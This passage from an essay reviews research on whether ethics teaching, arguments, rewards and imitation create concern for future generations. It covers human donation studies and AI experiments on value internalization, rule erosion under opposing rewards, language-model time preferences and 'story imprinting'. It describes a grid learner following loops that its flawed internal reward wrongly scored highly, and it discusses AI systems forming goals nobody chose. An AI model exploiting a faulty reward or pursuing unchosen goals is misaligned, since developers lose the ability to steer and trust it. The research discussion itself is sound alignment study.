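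Other studies of moral teaching have been less encouraging. In an earlier review, *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel (2013) found two laboratory studies of honesty and two studies of gifts to student charities. Together they suggested that ethics classes had no overall effect, though he thought there was too little research to conclude much. In 2014, he and Joshua Rust published a survey of American professors in which 60% of ethicists said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was wrong, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. But 37% of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, not much less than the 45% of the other professors, so years of reasoning had apparently changed the ethicists' beliefs much more than their diet.

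### Written arguments for giving

Written arguments allow a cleaner test because people can read them alone. In 2020, Matthew Lindauer and colleagues, including Singer, reported that an argument for helping distant strangers raised donations about as much as a picture of a child in need. The argument began with Singer's example of a child drowning in a shallow pond and explained why evolution might have led us to ignore people far away.

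The same year, Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman ran a competition to find an argument that would persuade people to give. They told readers they might win $10 and asked how much of it they would donate. In the winning argument, Lindauer and Singer wrote that $25 can save somebody from going blind and asked readers what they would pay to save their own child's sight. Its readers promised $3.98 on average, compared with $2.58 for people who read something unrelated. Schwitzgebel had earlier tried other philosophical arguments without success, and this one was picked because it did best, so its advantage may be partly luck.

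Asking readers about their own child is a fair step in an argument for impartiality, but it also makes them picture that child going blind. An argument about the year 3000 can't easily evoke a similar image, because readers have no child there to imagine. So the success of arguments about strangers alive today may not carry over to arguments about future people.

The few tests that concern future people had similar results. Coleman's short lesson didn't change people's priorities, and the appeals on behalf of future generations only changed people's answers on a questionnaire. Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues published a much larger experiment in 2024, in which more than 59,000 people in 63 countries either did one of eleven short exercises meant to increase concern about climate change or joined a control group. Writing a letter to a member of a future generation raised support for climate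 policies by 2.6%. But none of the exercises made people do more of a tedious number-searching task that paid for trees, and some made them do less, perhaps because the exercise had already used up their patience.

The people these letters are written to aren't very distant either. In *Responsibility to future generations*, a similar study, 478 participants wrote to somebody born in 2022 who would be 28 in 2050. That person was already alive, and many of the writers could expect to be alive in 2050 too.

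### From a dollar to a life's work

Laboratory experiments can only use small stakes. Players in *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future* started with €10 each, and a group of three had to give up €15 between them to keep the game going. That is a substantial amount for an economics experiment, but someone who gave up an equal share of it, €5, every week for forty years would still lose far less than someone who leaves a well-paid career.

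A small sacrifice may lead to larger ones. Someone who donates a few dollars may start to think of herself as a person who helps future generations, make friends who do the same, and later choose a job that lets her help more. But people also give small amounts so they can stop thinking about a problem, and the experiments end too soon to show which is more common.

Averages are also hard to interpret, because an extra dollar per person could mean that everyone gives slightly more or that one person in ten gives the whole $10. In Zaval's experiment, the essay raised both the share of people who gave anything, from 61% to 70%, and the average gift among those who gave. We can't learn much from either change about people who devote their lives to a cause. If one adult in ten thousand would do that for the far future, a sample of 300 probably won't include any of them, and their motives may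 differ from those that lead other people to give an extra dollar.

The difference in timescale is a harder problem. In *Neural mechanisms underlying interindividual differences in intergenerational sustainable behavior*, which also used real successors, the next generation came to the laboratory about seven days later, and a million years is roughly fifty million times as long. The people who come next week already exist, speak the same language and would certainly like the money, but a participant can reasonably doubt all of that about somebody a million years from now.

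Surveys suggest that most people care less about future people the further away in time they live, but answers to a questionnaire may not predict how much people will give. If donors think of all future people simply as strangers they'll never meet, the extra distance may make little difference. Researchers could test this by asking people to donate to a charity that promises to spend the money in 10, 100 or 1,000 years. If people gave less for the later dates, they might care less about those who would benefit, or they might just doubt that any charity will keep a promise for 1,000 years. The researchers would have to ask donors how much they care about the recipients and whether they trust the promise.

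A longer experiment could test whether people sacrifice for future people because of arguments or because of social approval. One group could read the case for longtermism by themselves, a second could spend an evening a week with likeable people who admire concern for the future but never argue for it, and a third could do both. After two years, the researchers would offer everyone a way to secretly give a month's pay to a cause that could benefit only people in later centuries. If people give because of the argument, the solitary readers should give about as much as the group that did both. If they give because of approval, the solitary readers should have lost interest long before the offer, while the second group should still give without being able to explain very well why.

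## Experiments with artificial learners

Even a two-year experiment with people would miss most of what rewarded them, because nobody can record every smile or proud thought. When the learner is a computer program, researchers write the reward themselves, so they can check whether the program keeps pursuing a goal after the reward stops and whether it pursues anything the reward never covered. The results are also relevant to the argument about AI in which the puzzle arose.

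### A caregiver who leaves

Children often keep behaving as their parents taught them even when the parents aren't there to praise them. In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) built a simple learner to study how this could work. It moves around a five-by-five grid with three obstacles and a green square. Each step forward carries a penalty of 0.045, but turning on the spot carries none. A simulated caregiver gives the learner a reward of 0.4 whenever it reaches the green square, so even a walk of eight squares, with a total penalty of 0.36, leaves a net gain.

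After 6,000 rounds, the researchers removed the caregiver. The learner soon stopped reaching the green square, much as the girl in the earlier example stopped giving up her Saturdays. Walking still carried a penalty and no longer brought any reward. When the caregiver stayed, the learner kept improving until it was nearly perfect.

Another version of the learner had a second neural network that learned to predict the caregiver's reward from the state of the grid and the learner's action. After the caregiver left, the learner received this prediction as its reward. It kept reaching the green square as often as the learner whose caregiver stayed.

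The behaviour persisted because the second network learned only from rewards the caregiver had given. If the caregiver's absence had counted as a long run of zero rewards, the network would have learned to predict zero, and the behaviour would have disappeared. Byrnes's account of compassion relies on the same condition, that learning stops when nobody is around. The experiment shows that such an arrangement can preserve a goal, but not that human brains have such an arrangement.

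Rong and Kleiman-Weiner also tested whether the goal carried over to harder grids by training learners on grids with one obstacle and then giving them grids with five. They used a "frozen" learner, which could no longer learn, as the baseline, and an "oracle", which still received the caregiver's true rewards, as the upper limit. The learner with the internal reward did better than the frozen one, and any shortfall from the oracle was small enough to be due to chance. This may be because judging whether a single step would please the caregiver is easier than planning a whole route, so a learner can apply that judgement to a new grid before it can plan a route there.

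In another experiment, the caregiver rewarded the learner for helping. A boulder blocked another character's path, and the caregiver gave the reward when that character reached its own goal. After the caregiver left, the learner with the internal reward kept moving boulders out of the way in new grids, while the learner without it stopped.

The helper still differs from someone who works for the year 3000, because it was present when the other character arrived and got its internal reward at that moment. In a closer parallel, the learner would clear a path for a character that arrived after the learner's round had ended. The caregiver would then have to reward it for moving the boulder. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out that a simple learner rewarded this way would treat moving boulders as the goal, so it might move them even where nobody needed to pass. Similarly, a woman whose friends praise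 her for working on the far future might come to value the work more than the people it is meant to help.

The internal reward could also lead the learner away from what the caregiver wanted, even while giving it plenty of feedback on its own behaviour. When the researchers trained the second network on a twelfth of the data, the learner's internal reward rose after the caregiver left, but the learner reached the green square less and less often because it had found loops that the network mistakenly scored highly. Each doubling of the data had cut the network's error about tenfold, so with a twelfth of the data the error would be almost 4,000 times as large if that trend held.

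### How long a lesson lasts

It is harder for a value to survive when somebody rewards the opposite behaviour than when rewards merely stop. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, analyse this mathematically. Their agent can either finish a task or keep a rule of conduct that gets in the way. At first people always reward it for keeping the rule, but later it enters a training environment that rewards only the task. If it gives all its experience equal weight and starts out undecided, it breaks the rule with probability

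(1 + *n*) / (2 + *h* + *n*),

where *h* is how many times people rewarded it for keeping the rule and *n* is how many times the new environment has rewarded breaking it.

The probability of breaking the rule reaches one half when *n* equals *h*, so it takes 1,000 opposite lessons to undo 1,000 lessons. The agent will probably break the rule at least once much earlier, within about 37 opposite lessons. An agent that forgets older lessons changes much sooner. If each new experience moves it a tenth of the way towards the latest result, seven opposite lessons are enough to change what it usually does, however long its first training lasted.

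The girl's learning rule is forgetful in this way because α stays the same however much she has learned. If α shrank as she gained experience, a long childhood in which kindness was rewarded would protect her concern for future people much better. To predict how many unrewarding Saturdays that concern could last through, we would need to know whether people learn desires in this forgetful way.

The agent in this model behaves in a new situation as it did before any training, unless it can group that situation with similar ones it has met. The girl's example had the same gap, because her rewards don't determine whether she sees a person in 2300 as similar to her neighbour. Brennan and colleagues also ran experiments with small neural networks, in which memory again affected how long the training lasted, but they say this doesn't establish that large AI systems work the same way.

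### How language models weigh later rewards

Language models are AI systems that learn to predict the next word in huge amounts of human writing. Developers usually then train them further with rewards based on people's ratings. Since 2025, several groups have asked these models to choose between some money now and more later, as economists ask people to do.

*EconEvals* (2025) gave 16 models a choice between $100 now and a larger sum after a delay of one month to five years. Their answers implied annual interest rates of 3.8% to 11.4%, and newer models were generally more consistent. *Artificial Finance* (2025) compared seven models with people in 53 countries and found that the models were near the patient end. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) found that models discounted the future three to eight times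 less steeply than people did.

These results don't show how much the models care about the far future. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that the choices of GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, closely follow a hyperbolic curve, as people's often do. On such a curve, an amount *A* that arrives after *D* days is worth

*A* / (1 + *kD*).

For people, Rios-Sialer and colleagues use a *k* of about 0.013. At that rate, a benefit a year away keeps about 17% of its value and one a thousand years away keeps about 0.02%, which would still give Bostrom's 10³⁸ lives enormous weight. With ordinary exponential discounting at 3.8% a year, the lowest rate in *EconEvals*, a benefit a thousand years away keeps about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ of its value. So a learner that looks impatient over a year can still give benefits a thousand years away far more weight than a learner that looks patient. We can't infer how either would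 value such distant benefits from its choices about money over a few months or years.

The models' patience is also unreliable. Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. Some versions set a deadline of one to five years, which only the smaller sum could meet. The small model the researchers studied most closely still chose the larger sum about half the time, and its choice depended heavily on the order of the options. Only some of the most capable commercial models nearly always chose correctly. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models' choices didn't follow a regular discounting pattern. Several models in *Artificial Finance* valued money more the later it came.

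The wording of the prompt can matter too. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, found that two models designed to reason at length chose later rewards when the prompt encouraged them to think about the future. *EconEvals*, by contrast, found that adding a user's name to the question made almost no difference. But it asked each model to choose on behalf of a user, so the answers may be closer to financial advice than to the model's own preference.

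### Concern that comes from text

If a language model showed a stable concern for the distant future, we couldn't conclude that it learned this from reward, because its training text includes a lot of what people have written about future generations and it may only be repeating their views. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's learner had no such text, and the researchers knew every reward it received, but it had no concept of a future generation. Neither kind of learner can show whether frequent reward alone would lead a mind that understands the far future to care about it.

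However, researchers can test the effect of text alone. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, learned to reproduce 6,000 short stories. In each story, a character argued for prioritizing either future generations or people alive today. In one set, the characters who favored future generations owned things like a Yale sweatshirt, while those who favored people alive today owned things like a cup from Wichita State, a less prestigious university. The training adjusted the model to predict the stories' words and never rewarded it for caring about anyone.

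When the researchers then asked the model about moral priorities, 54.8% of its answers favoured future generations, up from 25.2% before the training. When they assigned the universities at random, the figure was 27.5%, and when they swapped them, it was 21.1%. In related experiments, models picked up more habits from characters who resembled them, such as polite and helpful characters. The researchers therefore suspect that the model represents itself as something like a graduate of an elite university.

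This is a little like Byrnes's 13-year-olds copying 17-year-olds, except that the model got no reward for resembling anyone. So copying can change at least a machine's stated values in the way Millidge describes. A model can also copy a preference that is only implied. In another of the experiments, the narration suggested only through body language that a character liked or disliked working on spreadsheets. A model trained on stories where the character liked spreadsheets chose a spreadsheet task over comforting somebody 66% of the time, compared with 16% for a model trained on stories where the character disliked them.

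*NormGym* (2026) found much less learning from example. Its language-model agents had to work out a social rule by interacting with others. They learned most from breaking the rule themselves and hardly anything from watching others keep it. One agent kept a mistaken belief through 173 moves by other agents that contradicted it, and corrected it only when it broke the rule itself. But these agents were learning what the rule was, which is different from coming to value it.

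The concern for future generations in *Story Imprinting* may also be shallow. When choosing between fictional charities, the model picked the future-focused one 16.3% of the time before training, 71.8% after stories in which graduates of elite universities argued for the future, and 69.2% after stories in which the universities were random. So stories that argued both sides greatly changed its choice of charity but barely changed its answers about moral priorities. We would expect a settled value to affect both. A better test would be to reward the model for present-focused answers and count how many rewards it took to reverse the change.

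### Whether frequent feedback makes alignment easy

The first commenter in the 2022 exchange thought that frequent feedback was encouraging for AI alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. The commenter reasoned that evolution was under no pressure to make human values hard to learn, so they should be easy to learn. Developers who give an AI frequent feedback on the right things should then be able to teach it the values they want.

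This would work only if frequent feedback is what makes human values reliable and AI systems learn from it in a similar enough way. Developers must also be able to give frequent, accurate feedback on what they care about. They can rate an answer's politeness within seconds, but they can't wait fifty years to see whether an AI's advice made the world better. De Font-Reaulx suggests, as a partial solution, that an AI could infer people's attitudes to unfamiliar outcomes from the values they have already shown. That would help the AI predict what people want, but wouldn't by itself make the AI care about it.

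People who find this argument convincing add that developers have much more control than evolution did. Developers, unlike evolution, choose the training data and can correct mistakes along the way. One sceptic replied that the difference in timing may be smaller than it looks. If reproductive success is measured by grandchildren, evolution's feedback took about fifty years, compared with perhaps five months for a large training run. But an AI thinks so fast that it might do as much thinking in those months as a person does in a lifetime.

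Bostrom's concern for the far future doesn't seem to come from frequent feedback, which is a problem for the optimistic argument. The commenter's proposal to instil such goals by imitation works only if imitation passes on the motive as well as the words. *Story Imprinting* gives some support to this, because imitation changed the model's stated values. But the result depended on whose sweatshirt a character was wearing, so developers who rely on imitation may instil things they didn't intend.

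Bostrom's case can also support the opposite conclusion, that someone who controls all of a learner's rewards may still not control what it comes to want. If a boy whose rewards came from food, friends and books can grow up to worry about other galaxies, an AI that gets constant feedback for helping its users could develop a goal for the year 3000 that nobody chose.

This argument assumes that some people really value the far future, and that they came to do so through generalisation or reasoning that nobody steered. If Bostrom's concern for the far future came from the approval of people he admired, frequent feedback did shape it, and someone who had tracked that approval might have predicted the result. The argument also assumes that AI systems form new goals as people do, and it is worrying only if those goals are bad. Parents who teach their daughter to help the neighbours, for example,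 may be delighted when she starts to care about people in other centuries.

Optimists can add that cases like Bostrom's are rare, and that most people who grow up with ordinary rewards end up with ordinary concerns. This rarity is less reassuring for AI, because developers can run many copies of one trained model. If that model were the exception, every copy would start with the same unusual goal.

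Both arguments depend on how a learner generalises, which the frequency of its rewards doesn't determine. The girl in the earlier example could learn very different values from the same experiences. Similarly, developers who know only what they rewarded, and how often, can't tell what goals an AI has learned.
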